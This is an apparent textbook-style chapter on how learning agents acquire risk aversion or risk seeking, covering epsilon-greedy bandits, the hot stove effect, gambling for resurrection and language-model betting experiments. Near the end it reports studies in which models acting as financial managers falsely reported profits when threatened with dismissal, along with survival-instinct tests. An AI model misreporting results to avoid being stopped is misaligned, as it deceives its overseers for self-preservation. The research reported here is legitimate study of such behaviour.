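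| Design | What it optimises | What it gives up | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | The CPT value of the whole return, judged at the start | The Bellman equation, and agreement with the preferences the agent would have later | Episodes have a clear beginning and end, and the designer can freeze the policy |
| Recurse | A distorted value of each step, nested inside the one before | The CPT value of the total result, and preferences that do not depend on the length of a step | Steps have a natural length, such as one decision a day, and quick learning matters more than matching how people judge totals |
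| Equilibrium | The CPT value from each moment onwards, given what the agent will do later | The highest value at the start, and so far any practical way to learn probability-weighted choices from samples | The agent or the person it serves will reconsider the plan, and nobody can prevent that |

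## A learning algorithm that becomes risk averse without being told to

Committing, recursing and planning for an equilibrium all build a risk attitude into the objective. A learning algorithm can also become risk averse when its designer asks only for a high average reward. Haupt and Narayanan (2024) prove in *Risk preferences of learning algorithms* that this happens with epsilon-greedy, one of the simplest and most widely used learning rules.

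### Two levers with the same average

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the lever it pulls. In the main example, one lever always pays 0 and the other pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both levers average 0, so an agent that cares only about the average payoff has no reason to prefer either.

Epsilon-greedy tracks the average payoff of each lever so far. With probability 1 − ε it pulls the lever with the higher average, breaking ties at random. With probability ε it explores by picking a lever at random. Unlike the Q-learning rules that learn at different rates from good and bad surprises, it gives every payoff the same weight.

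If ε stays at 0.1, the algorithm pulls the lever with the higher estimated payoff 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The table shows how the first few payoffs of the risky lever affect what happens next.

| Risky payoffs so far | Average | Chance of pulling the risky lever next | Average wait for the next risky pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 95% | 1 round |
| +1, −1 | 0 | 50% | 2 rounds |
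| +1, −1, −1 | −1/3 | 5% | 20 rounds |
| −1 | −1 | 5% | 20 rounds |
| −1, +1 | 0 | 50% | 2 rounds |

After a lucky first pull, the algorithm keeps pulling the risky lever and soon corrects its overestimate. After an unlucky one, it waits about 20 rounds for a random try, which is as likely to lower the total further as to bring it back to zero. Because it corrects overestimates quickly and underestimates slowly, the algorithm is more likely to be underestimating the lever at any given moment.

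### The random walk behind the proof

The safe lever always gives a reward of 0, so the algorithm's preference depends only on the total it has received from the risky lever. Haupt and Narayanan call this total the advantage walk. Each pull of the risky lever is as likely to raise the total as to lower it. But with ε at 0.1, the total changes in 95% of rounds when it is above zero and in 5% when it is below.

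Their proof first shows that the time since the total last crossed zero grows without limit. If the total is positive now, it has stayed positive through every pull since that crossing, and the algorithm pulls the risky lever in nearly every round while the total is above zero. A symmetric random walk stays positive for *n* steps with probability about 1/√(π*n*), which is 5.6% for 100 steps and 0.56% for 10,000. Staying negative is much easier because the total hardly moves when it is below zero. The chance that the algorithm favours the risky lever therefore shrinks towards zero.

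The size of the effect follows from the fact that every pull is a fair bet, so the total is zero on average at any time. A positive total has been moving in nearly every round and is usually large, while a negative one has moved rarely and is usually small. They can balance only if the total is positive less often. In the long run, the typical size on each side is proportional to the square root of the share of rounds in which the total moves. With ε fixed at 0.1, the chance that the total is positive is therefore

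$$\frac{\sqrt{0.05}}{\sqrt{0.05}+\sqrt{0.95}}\approx 19\%$$

With ε at 0.01 it is 6.6%, and it approaches zero only as ε does.

The average payoff becomes accurate as pulls accumulate, but the preference persists because epsilon-greedy uses only the ranking of the averages. An average of −0.001 puts the risky lever second, just as an average of −1 does.

### Relaxing the conditions

The theorem assumes that ε shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that the expected number of random tries grows without limit. Any epsilon-greedy algorithm must meet both conditions to eventually settle on the best lever. The theorem also assumes that one lever has a constant payoff at least as high as each other lever's average payoff, and that the other levers have symmetric payoffs.

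Haupt and Narayanan ran simulations outside these conditions, 100 runs each, with ε equal to 1/*t* in round *t*. The algorithm still chose the safe lever most of the time when the risky payoffs had a long tail of high values. In another simulation, the only constant lever paid −1, and three better levers had payoffs spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.25, −0.5 to 0.5, and −1 to 1. Of those three, the algorithm chose the safest most often and the riskiest least, but it did not choose the safest exclusively.

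In the most troubling simulation in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026), the risky lever had the best average payoff. It paid between −1 and 1.2, for an average of 0.1, while the safe lever always paid 0 and a third lever always paid −1. After 1,000 rounds, the algorithm still chose the safe lever more than half the time.

In theory the algorithm eventually favors the better lever, but this can take far longer than anyone would realistically run it. With ε equal to 1/*t*, it makes an average of about 7.5 random choices in the first 1,000 rounds, or 2.5 for each of the three levers. If it started with a bad draw from the risky lever, it would need around six trillion rounds to average ten random tries of that lever.

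### Correcting by weight

The first correction gives more weight to payoffs from choices that were unlikely. It replaces the average payoff of lever *a* with

$$\hat\mu_a=\frac{1}{N_a}\sum\frac{r}{\sqrt{\pi_a}}$$

where *N*ₐ is the number of times the algorithm has pulled the lever, the sum runs over those pulls, *r* is the payoff and πₐ is the probability with which the algorithm chose the lever in that round.

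With ε at 0.1, a payoff from the risky lever is multiplied by 4.5 when the lever is out of favour and by 1.03 when it is the favourite. The total now moves rarely but in large steps when it is below zero, and often but in small steps when it is above zero. The average squared movement per round is the same on both sides (0.05 × 4.5² ≈ 0.95 × 1.03² ≈ 1), so the total is positive half the time.

Dividing by πₐ instead of its square root fully compensates for how rarely the algorithm samples the lever, but it makes the algorithm prefer risk. A payoff from the out-of-favour lever would count 20 times, and the total would rise above zero so quickly that the algorithm would favour the risky lever about 81% of the time. In the simulations, this version did choose the risky lever most of the time.

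The theorem for the square-root version requires enough exploration, at a rate that the 2026 paper and the online version of the 2024 paper both give as ε = *t*^(1/2+κ), with κ between 0 and ½. This exceeds 1 from the second round on, so it cannot be a probability. The theorem is evidently missing a minus sign, since an appendix to the online version of the 2024 paper gives the exponent as −1/2 + κ and the simulations use *t*^(−0.49).

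When ε shrinks more slowly, as *t*^(−0.49), the algorithm explores about 65 times in 1,000 rounds. With ε equal to 1/*t*, the correction fails and the algorithm favours the safe lever again. A random try of the risky lever in round 1,000 would then get a weight of about 45, more than the typical size of the total by then (about 32). Only about four such tries are likely in the first 1,000 rounds, too few for chance to average out.

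The correction is fragile in other ways. The proof covers only two levers that both average 0, one of which always pays 0. In simulations, the algorithm was also risk neutral between two uncertain levers that averaged 0.5, but adding a third lever that always paid −1 made it favour the safer one again.

### Correcting by optimism

The second correction adds a bonus to levers that the algorithm has seldom tried:

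$$\hat\mu_a+\rho\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}}$$

Here *t* is the number of rounds so far and ρ sets the size of the bonus. A lever's bonus grows while the lever is neglected and shrinks when it is pulled often. Suppose ρ is 2, the algorithm has pulled each lever once, and the risky lever paid −1. After two rounds, the risky lever scores 0.67 and the safe one 1.67. After five rounds, four of them safe pulls, the risky lever scores 1.54 and the safe one 1.27, so the algorithm tries the risky lever again in the sixth round. Epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1 would have taken about 20 rounds to try it again.

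The bonus pulls the advantage walk's total back towards zero whenever the algorithm neglects the lever. Haupt and Narayanan prove that, with a large enough ρ, the algorithm eventually chooses all the levers tied for the highest average equally often, however many there are. In simulations, a ρ of 2 was large enough but 0.02 was not.

Optimism costs something when the neglected lever really is worse, because the algorithm has to keep paying to check it.

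### The hot stove effect

Organisation theorists described the mechanism long before anyone proved it for epsilon-greedy. In 1996, one of them, James March, simulated learners in simple bandit problems. According to *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* (DellaVigna and LiCalzi, 2001), March's learners tended to avoid risk among gains and seek it among losses, as people do in prospect theory, although the model had no probability weighting.

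Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the general mechanism the hot stove effect. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* traces the name to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on a stove lid again, even a cold one. Denrell and March found a bias against new options as well as risky ones. Learning more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory reduces the bias but also makes the learner persist longer with options that really are poor.

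A learner can underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner samples an option with a true average of zero twice, then ten more times if the first two payoffs averaged above zero and only once more if they did not. A first average of +1 shrinks to about 1/6 on average, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. With normally distributed payoffs and a standard deviation of 1, the final average is −0.141 in expectation and is negative 58.7% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias is −0.705, so the learner underestimates noisier options more.

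Learners that use Bayes' rule, and so allow for how little data they have, produce estimates that are correct when averaged across all learners. But Denrell proves that when payoffs are normally distributed and learners sample more after good results, most of them still end up with estimates that are too low.

### An optimal learner, and an option with rare losses

Denrell's earlier *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) showed that a risk-neutral learner can come to prefer a sure thing to a symmetric gamble with the same average, even if it follows an optimal learning policy. A learner earns less while exploring an uncertain option that turns out to be worse, so even an optimal learner should give up on the gamble after enough bad results. It then learns nothing new about the gamble by choosing the sure thing, so it has no reason to go back.

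The preference for safety can persist however long the learner trains, even when the safe option pays less on average. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and colleagues (2022) apply Denrell's result to a safe option that pays 1 and a risky option that pays 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner gives recent payoffs more weight by moving its estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new payoff, and a number β sets how strongly it favours the option with the higher estimate. In the long run, it chooses the safe option more often than the risky one whenever α(β + 1) is greater than 2.

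For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 3, the learner eventually chooses each option half the time. Given the true averages, the same choice rule would pick the risky option 82% of the time. An epsilon-greedy learner eventually overcomes this bias because its averages converge, but a learner whose estimates always follow recent payoffs never does.

Toyokawa and colleagues also ran online experiments with 585 people. In the three tasks where risky options paid more on average, participants whose choices implied a higher α(β + 1) took fewer risks. Those who relied more on what other group members chose took more risks, since copying brings people back to an option they would otherwise have stopped trying.

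The effect reverses when the risky option usually pays well and occasionally pays very badly. Suppose a lever pays +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1, for an average of 0. After six pulls, 53% of learners have seen only gains and prefer the lever to a certain 0. Denrell found that such negatively skewed options can produce risk seeking. With epsilon-greedy, the risk seeking does not last, because a loss of 9 makes the total negative unless at least nine gains came first. If the signs are reversed, so that the lever usually loses 1 and occasionally pays 9, 90% of learners lose on the first pull and start avoiding it.

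A learner with a short history avoids the lottery ticket and accepts the risk of a rare loss. Probability weighting has the opposite effect, since a person who overweights rare events buys the ticket and insures against the loss. The learner behaves more like people who learn the odds by sampling, who in many studies give rare events too little weight.

### Recommendations and loans

Haupt and Narayanan (2026) apply the theorem to systems that choose which product to show a customer and learn from the response. If the signal of how well a product suits customers is noisier for one product than another, the algorithm will show the noisier one less often, even if both suit customers equally well. A platform usually has better data on its own products than on outside sellers' products, so it could end up favouring its own without anyone intending it. The same mechanism would favour established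 sellers over new ones and mainstream content over niche content.

Haupt and Narayanan also worry about lending. If members of a minority group have more variable credit records, a learning algorithm may refuse them more often than other applicants who are just as likely to repay.

The evidence for these effects is the theorem and the simulations, with no data from a working platform or lender. If the payoff is whether a customer clicks or whether a borrower repays a standard loan, two options with the same average payoff also have the same variance, so this mechanism does not favor either. It applies only when options with the same average can differ in variance, as with minutes watched or profit per loan. Even with yes-or-no payoffs, a group with little data may suffer from the bias against new options.

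### Caution without a preference

A loss-averse agent and epsilon-greedy both avoid the ±1 lever, so you can't tell them apart from their choices alone. The loss-averse agent will refuse the lever however much it knows, because the lever's CPT value is −0.60 with the 1992 parameters. If epsilon-greedy can see forgone payoffs, meaning what the lever it did not pull would have paid, its estimate of the risky lever improves in every round, and in the long run it is equally likely to favour either lever. Information about forgone payoffs also increases risk taking in Denrell's model.

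Whether an agent sees forgone payoffs often depends on the task. A trading agent can watch the price of a share it did not buy, but a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The same algorithm could therefore appear willing to take risks when trading but risk averse when lending. More exploration also makes it less risk averse, as the 6.6% and 19% figures show.

Conversely, an agent that has a risk attitude can behave as if it were risk neutral. DellaVigna and LiCalzi model an agent that knows the available gambles and picks the one most likely to reach a target, which it sets at the average of its past results. The agent avoids risk when it expects to beat the target and seeks risk when it expects to miss it. With symmetric payoffs, the target eventually settles at a level where the agent picks the gamble with the highest average payoff, even though its attitude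 to risk has not changed.

This test works only while the agent is still learning. If a designer freezes the choices of an epsilon-greedy agent after a bad start, the agent will keep avoiding the risky lever whatever it observes, and the designer can learn why only from its training history.

Training a new agent on the old one's records can pass on the same bias. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that under many standard bandit algorithms, each lever's recorded average is too low in expectation. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) finds that the size of the bias depends on the algorithm. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the recorded average can also be too high if the analyst uses the data to decide when to stop the experiment and which lever to report, for example by reporting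 the one that looks best at the end.

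## Agents that gamble when they are close to ruin

An agent that knows all the odds has no sampling bias, but it can still act cautiously or recklessly depending on how close it is to running out of money, time or a user's patience. In the reckless case, called gambling for resurrection, an agent that is behind or near ruin takes a bad bet because only a win can restore its position.

Economists use the phrase "gambling for resurrection" for failing banks and firms. Suppose a bank has assets worth 102 million dollars and owes its depositors 100 million, so its owners' stake is worth 2 million. The bank can hold safe bonds, which keeps the stake at 2 million. It can also make a loan that gains 20 million or loses 40 million with equal probability, for an average loss of 10 million. The owners have 22 million if the loan succeeds and nothing if it fails, so the loan raises the average value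 of their stake from 2 million to 11 million. The depositors, or whoever insures them, lose 19 million on average.

The owners come out ahead because limited liability means they cannot lose more than they put in. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn, in *The BLOOS Rule/Gamble for Resurrection*, blames this asymmetry for the excessive risks that banks took before the financial crisis. But *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) found that distressed banks reduced their risk in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, despite this incentive. They slowed their lending, issued shares and cut dividends to a similar extent in both periods, although regulation differed greatly.

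A learning agent can end up in the bank's position for any of three reasons. It may judge outcomes against a reference point it has fallen below, it may be unable to lose more than it has left, or all its options may lead to a catastrophe.

### A sure loss against a chance to avoid it

Suppose an agent with the 1992 prospect theory parameters must either lose 100 dollars for certain or take a 50% chance of losing *X* dollars and otherwise lose nothing. CPT gives an even chance of a loss a weight of 0.454, so the agent gambles if

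$$0.454\times 2.25\,X^{0.88}<2.25\times 100^{0.88}$$

Loss aversion cancels out, as it did for the casino gambler who was losing, which leaves

$$X<100\times\Big(\frac{1}{0.454}\Big)^{1/0.88}\approx 245$$

A risk-neutral agent would accept the gamble only if the possible loss were 200 dollars or less. Either the flattening value curve or the low weight on an even chance would, on its own, raise that limit to about 220 dollars. At 245 dollars the gamble loses 122.50 dollars on average, which is 22.50 more than the sure loss, but the agent accepts it for the chance to get back to zero.

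If the reference point drops by 100 dollars, as if the agent had already accepted that loss, the possible results are the same in dollars, but the agent sees a choice between no change and an even chance of gaining 100 or losing *X* − 100. It gambles only if *X* is below about 136 dollars. Loss aversion no longer cancels out, so the agent is more cautious than a risk-neutral one.

Under this mechanism, even a rich agent gambles when it is behind for the day, as the naive casino gambler did.

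### An assistant that cannot lose more than it has

In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents with a budget. Rewards add to the budget and losses reduce it. When it reaches zero, the agent has to stop and collects nothing more.

Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. A satisfied user adds 10 to the total, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The user ends the conversation if the total reaches zero. The assistant knows the odds and can choose between three replies. The last column of the table applies when the total is 10, so the assistant can lose at most 10.

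| Reply | Possible results | True average | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extreme, very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

With one reply left, the assistant gives the extreme answer even though the moderate one is better for the user. It would do this at any satisfaction level below 50.

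With more replies left, the value of a budget *b* has two parts:

$$v_t(b)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(-b,\,R)\big]+\sum_{b'>0}P(b'\mid b)\,v_{t+1}(b')$$

Here *R* is the next reward and *b′* is the budget after it. The first term, the capped reward, favours recklessness because the agent ignores any loss beyond its budget. The second term, the value of carrying on, favours caution because it counts only the futures in which the agent survives.

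When the budget is low, the number of rounds left determines which term dominates. At a satisfaction of 10, the extreme answer has a 5% chance of ending the conversation. If later rounds are worth about 7 each, this risk lowers the expected total by about 0.35 for every remaining round. The assistant could instead climb safely to 20 by asking ten questions, but each question earns 1 instead of about 7, a total loss of roughly 60. By this estimate, asking is better only if around 180 or more rounds remain. This is consistent with Ornia and colleagues' exact solution, in which the agent abandons the extreme answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

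They also prove that an agent with a large enough budget is risk neutral, because no run of bad luck could exhaust it. The budget needed shrinks as the end approaches.

In this example, when satisfaction is 20 or less, the moderate answer ends the conversation 10% of the time, while the extreme answer ends it only 5% of the time. The extreme answer is therefore better on both terms, and only the question is safer.

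### Why a bigger penalty does not help

Raising the penalty for a very dissatisfied user has no effect once the penalty exceeds the assistant's budget. An assistant with a budget of 10 treats a loss of 100 and a loss of 1,000 alike, as a loss of 10.

Ornia and colleagues prove that changing the rewards can still prevent a bad outcome if some other action shares no outcomes with the one that causes it, and the designer rewards that other action enough. In this example, the other action is asking a question, which always leaves the user neutral. With one reply left and a satisfaction of 10, the assistant asks the question if the bonus for a neutral user is more than 8. A bonus for satisfied users would not help, since the extreme answer satisfies users slightly more often than the moderate one. Rewarding neutral users prevents the disaster, but the user gets a question worth 1 instead of an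 answer worth 7.

Their other remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead. They estimate that the number of extra rounds needed grows with the value at stake and shrinks as the gap in survival probability between the two actions widens. This also makes the agent cautious instead of reckless. An assistant that plans hundreds of rounds ahead keeps asking questions when satisfaction is low.

The most direct fix is to count the full loss in the agent's reward. The last-round averages are then 1, 7 and 4.5, and the assistant gives the moderate answer. Ornia and colleagues do not consider this fix because they assume that rewards stop when the budget runs out. The fix also requires someone to measure the harm after the conversation has ended.

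Partial liability may not remove the incentive to gamble. Noe and Smith, in *The Buck Stops Where?*, describe laws under which bank shareholders could lose a multiple of their investment, such as twice the amount. If the assistant could lose 20, twice its budget, the extreme answer would still be worth 8.5 and the moderate one 7. The limit would have to be at least 50 to remove the incentive.

### When every option leads to ruin

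Chen's agent bears every loss in full and still gambles near ruin in some environments. It maximises the average discounted reward, and when its stock of a resource falls to zero, it receives a penalty and the episode ends. Whether it becomes cautious or reckless near zero depends on whether its prospects are improving.

| | Growth | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | −16 |
| Risky action | 65% chance of +24, 35% of −30 | 40% chance of +30, 60% of −50 |
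| Average of the risky action | +5.1 | −18 |
| Value of ruin | −100 | −100,000 |
| Best action far from ruin | Risky | Safe |
| Best action near ruin | Safe, in the 30 states nearest zero | Risky, in the 16 states nearest zero |

In the growth example, a loss of 30 would ruin an agent whose stock is 30 or less. The agent passes up the option with the higher average until it has a large enough reserve, because ruin would forfeit all its future gains.

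In the decline example, an agent with a stock of 16 is ruined if it takes the safe action once. That action has a value of −16 − 0.95 × 100,000 = −95,016, while the gamble has a value of about −86,800. Both actions lose on average, so the agent will eventually be ruined. The gamble is better because a win postpones ruin, and discounting makes later ruin count for less. In all 69 declining environments that Chen tested, gambling was the best action in the states nearest ruin.

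Agents gamble near ruin only if ruin is worse than continuing to lose. If the penalty for ruin in the decline example were zero, the agent would take the safe step into ruin, because ruin would end its losses.

Chen also compares the agent with a loss-averse person by dividing the fall in the agent's value function after a loss by the rise after a win. In the growth example, this ratio is highest near the edge of the safe zone and settles at about 2.23 as the stock grows. The value function itself approaches 102, the value of gambling for ever with no risk of ruin. If each win multiplies the remaining shortfall by *z*, the Bellman equation requires

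$$0.95\,\big(0.65\,z+0.35\,z^{-1.25}\big)=1$$

The exponent 1.25 is the size of a loss divided by the size of a win. The solution is *z* ≈ 0.60, so a win cuts the shortfall by about 40% and a loss raises it by about 89%. The increase is about 2.23 times the cut.

This ratio is close to Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion estimate of 2.25, but the match depends on the chosen parameters. With wins and losses of equal size, the ratio is 1.55 when the chance of winning is 55% and 4.34 when it is 80%. The ratio also does not measure what the agent will accept, because far from ruin the agent takes the risky action every time, whatever the ratio. Chen does not claim that the mechanism explains human loss aversion.

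To check that an agent could learn this behaviour without knowing the odds, Chen trained a Q-learning agent for 500,000 episodes in each of the two environments, with half its actions chosen at random. The agent learned to play safe near ruin in growth and to gamble near ruin in decline. Its learned values had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact ones in growth and 1.00 in decline, though a high correlation is easy to achieve in decline because the penalty of 100,000 dominates all the values.

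### Telling the mechanisms apart

An observer who sees only a bad bet near ruin cannot tell which mechanism produced it, but changing the agent's situation can.

| Change | Agent below its reference point | Agent with limited liability | Agent facing catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the reference point to the current position | Stops taking the bad bet | No effect | No effect |
| Charge the agent its full losses | No effect | Stops | No effect |
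| Let the agent carry on below zero, with its debts | No effect | Stops | Stops |

Without the boundary in Chen's decline example, the agent chooses between losing 16 and losing 18 per step, and it plays safe everywhere. Removing the boundary also stops the assistant from gambling, so only making the agent bear the full loss can show whether the cause is limited liability or catastrophe. An agent may gamble for more than one of these reasons, and then a single change will reduce the gambling without ending it.

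Each cause needs a different fix. If the cause is the reference point, the designer has to choose another one or drop the prospect theory objective. Penalizing losses the agent already counts will not help in that case. If the cause is limited liability, the designer has to measure the harm to others and penalize the agent for it. An agent facing catastrophe needs a way out that does not lead to ruin, or a smaller penalty for ruin. Raising the penalty to discourage failure could make it gamble more, because postponing ruin becomes more valuable.

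### Language models at a slot machine

Several recent experiments give language models money to bet with. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine that pays three times the bet 30% of the time, so the player loses an average of 10 cents per dollar bet. Each model started with 100 dollars and could stop at any time. In one version every bet was 10 dollars, and in the other the model chose a bet of 5 to 100 dollars each round. Each model played 1,600 games of each version, across 32 variants of the prompt.

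When bets were fixed, 0% to 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models chose their own bets, 5% to 72% did. The models are small or fairly old, and the weakest results came from Llama-3.1-8B.

Lee and colleagues then changed the rules for that model one at a time, with 100 games per rule (200 for the second).

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average bet | Average rounds |
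|---|---|---|---|
| 70 dollars every round | 2% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
| Model chooses once, up to 70 dollars | 5% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| Model chooses every round, up to 70 dollars | 85% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
| Model chooses every round, up to 100 dollars | 80% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

They conclude that bankruptcy rises because the model can choose a new stake after a loss, which is when loss chasing happens. The model bet again after its first loss in every game where it could change the bet, compared with 18% of games with a fixed 70-dollar bet. But its average bet was smallest under the third rule. It went bankrupt because it kept playing a losing game, and the table does not show that it raised its bets to win the money back.

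Lee and colleagues also measure the share of its balance that a model bets. After a loss, this share rose by an average of 58% when models chose their bets and by 10% when bets were fixed. However, a loss raises the share even if the bet stays the same. A player who bets 30 dollars out of 100, loses and bets 30 again has raised the share by 43%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the measure as exposure to risk after a loss. They also count every fall in the share as zero, which raises the average. Some of the bankruptcies involved no chasing. Of the 769 games in which Gemini-2.5-Flash went bankrupt, 320 ended on a single large first bet.

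Neither limited liability nor a catastrophe can explain these results. The models could not bet more than they had, so they bore their losses in full, and they could expect no future gains that ruin would take away. An agent that maximised its expected final balance would never bet. The remaining explanations are that the models judged outcomes against a reference point, held mistaken beliefs about luck, or tended to act like gamblers when the prompt described a casino.

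A second game gives some support to the reference-point explanation. Lee and colleagues let the models choose between stopping and three gambles that all lose money on average but differ in how much the result varies. The most and least variable gambles have the same expected loss. Without a goal, about 19% of games ended in bankruptcy. When the prompt told the models to set their own target, about 36% did, and the models chose the most variable gamble more often. An instruction to maximise reward had almost no effect on bankruptcy. A target above the current balance can act as a reference point that the model has not yet reached. The models also raised their stated target in 25% to 37% of the games with a goal. However, the goal's effect on bankruptcy ranged from 0.3 percentage points for one model to 33 for another, and the experiment did not vary the size of the target, which would have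 been a more direct test.

The effect of letting models choose their bets depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. One prompt contained all five of the researchers' additions, including a self-set goal and a hint that the machine might have a hidden pattern. With that prompt and equal maximum bets, three of the models went bankrupt 7 to 45 percentage points more often on average when they could choose their bets than when bets were fixed. With the plain prompt, two of the three never went bankrupt under either rule. In another test, the difference between free and fixed betting fell from 22 percentage points to 8 when five models were told that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best.

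Stronger models also lose money when they bet, but for reasons that are harder to identify. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models historical data and had them bet on a simulated Premier League season, with the goal of maximizing long-run growth. Every model lost money on average over five runs, with the best losing 8%, and several went broke. The models had to place at least one bet on each matchday, though it could be tiny, and the bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%. A bettor who overestimates its edge can go broke under those conditions without chasing losses. For example, if a bet that doubles the stake wins half the time, the correct stake is zero under the Kelly rule, which sizes bets for the fastest long-run growth. A model that follows the rule but believes the chance of winning is 60% would bet a fifth of its money each time.

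### An agent that is failing or expects to be stopped

Ornia and colleagues also gave language models a choice in which limited liability makes a bad bet optimal. The model starts with 1 dollar and plays three rounds. Each round it can take a sure dollar or toss a coin to win or lose 10 dollars, and the game ends if it runs out of money. If the balance cannot fall below zero, the best strategy that starts with the coin toss ends with 6.88 dollars on average, compared with 6.50 for the best strategy that starts with the sure dollar.

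OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all tossed the coin when told to spend as much time computing as they needed, but took the dollar when told to answer quickly. Two models without extended reasoning took the dollar when told to spend as much time as they needed. With ten rounds to play, all five models took the dollar. The reasoning that o3 and Gemini gave capped the loss at zero, which shows that a model can work out that it has limited liability and act on it. Claude's reasoning counted a debt of 9 dollars, but Claude still tossed the coin. This is an illustration, not a statistical test, and the prompt told the models to maximise expected returns.

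Other experiments threaten the model's survival without offering a gamble. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents had to cross a lethal zone to fetch treasure. GPT-4o agents often stopped at the edge of the zone or turned back, while Gemini and Claude agents went straight for the treasure.

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models each act as a company's financial manager and told them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported the accounts correctly in the two profitable years. By the third year of losses, each model reported a false profit in 40% to 80% of its five runs. False reporting is misconduct rather than gambling, and the study compared profitable years with loss-making ones, so it does not show how much the threat of dismissal contributed.

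Agents may also persist with a failing project, a related behaviour that depends on the setting. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, asked OpenAI's o4-mini to divide $20 million between two company divisions, one of which it had funded before. On average, it gave that division $14.41 million after good results and $4.65 million after bad ones. In a separate scenario, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, feared for his job and was going through a divorce. It gave the failing division 69% of the money on average. Since this scenario changed many things at once and gave the character a financial stake in the division, it cannot show which pressure mattered or whether the model was just playing its part.

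*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that past spending had almost no effect on gpt-oss-120B's choices. Mentioning an earlier investment changed the share of answers that favoured continuing by at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people. The scenarios stated that the project had poor prospects, which made the right answer easy to see.

The theory predicts that an agent failing its task will gamble on an unlikely success if few steps remain and someone else bears the consequences of failure. It predicts that an agent with many steps left and a safe way to recover will be cautious, perhaps more than its user would like. These predictions apply to agents that maximise a known reward and know the odds. Nobody can write down a language model's objective that precisely, and the experiments above do not show that language models in general gamble when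 they expect to be stopped.

The theory suggests some precautions. A designer can penalize the agent for harm that occurs after its episode ends, and can keep it from setting and revising its own target. Chen's agent gambles in a declining environment only because ruin is worse than continuing to lose, so an agent that can report failure and hand over an unfinished task with little penalty should have less reason to try a long shot. The slot-machine experiments cannot test this, because the models could stop at any time without penalty and often kept playing.

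## A robot that must read risky human choices: the cup-stacking study

A robot that works beside people has to predict what they will do, and it will often be wrong if it ignores their attitudes to risk. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* with a robot arm that helps a person stack cups.

Five cups stand on a table between the person and the robot arm. The person can build a stable tower, which takes more effort but never falls and earns 20 points. An unstable tower earns 105 points but collapses 80% of the time, so it earns 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average, one more than the stable tower. The robot can pick up and place every cup, but it does not know which tower the person plans to build. If it reaches for the cup the person wants, the two get in each other's way.

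### Two models of the person

The "noisy rational" model, common in robotics, assumes that people usually choose the option with the higher average reward but sometimes do not. If R(*a*) is the average reward of action *a*, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\theta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\theta R(a')}}$$

The number θ measures how consistent the person is. With θ at 0.5, the model predicts that 38% of people build the stable tower. With θ at 0, people choose at random, so the share is 50%. The model cannot predict a higher share, because θ cannot be negative and the stable tower has the lower average reward.

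The "risk-aware" model uses the same formula but replaces R(*a*) with the CPT value of each action, so it can predict that most people take the option with the lower average reward.

Kwon and colleagues gave 50 people this choice online. Participants knew the points and watched five videos of each tower. The stable tower stood in all five of its videos, and the unstable tower stood in one. Most participants chose the stable tower. The researchers fitted both models to the shares of people who chose each tower and measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They reported its logarithm, and a lower value means a better fit. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 and the noisy rational model −1.3.

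If the logarithm is natural, −1.3 corresponds to a divergence of about 0.27. A 50:50 prediction would give that divergence if about 85% of participants chose the stable tower, so the noisy rational model apparently could get no closer to their choices than 50:50.

The risk-aware model's scores are weaker evidence for prospect theory than they seem. Since nobody could lose points, only three of the model's parameters mattered, and they were fitted to a single percentage. Any model that allows a majority to prefer the safe option could have done as well. The 1992 parameters predict the opposite choice, because they give a 20% chance a weight of 26%, which makes the unstable tower as good as a sure 23 points. The participants learned the odds from videos, though, and people who learn odds by sampling often give rare events too little weight.

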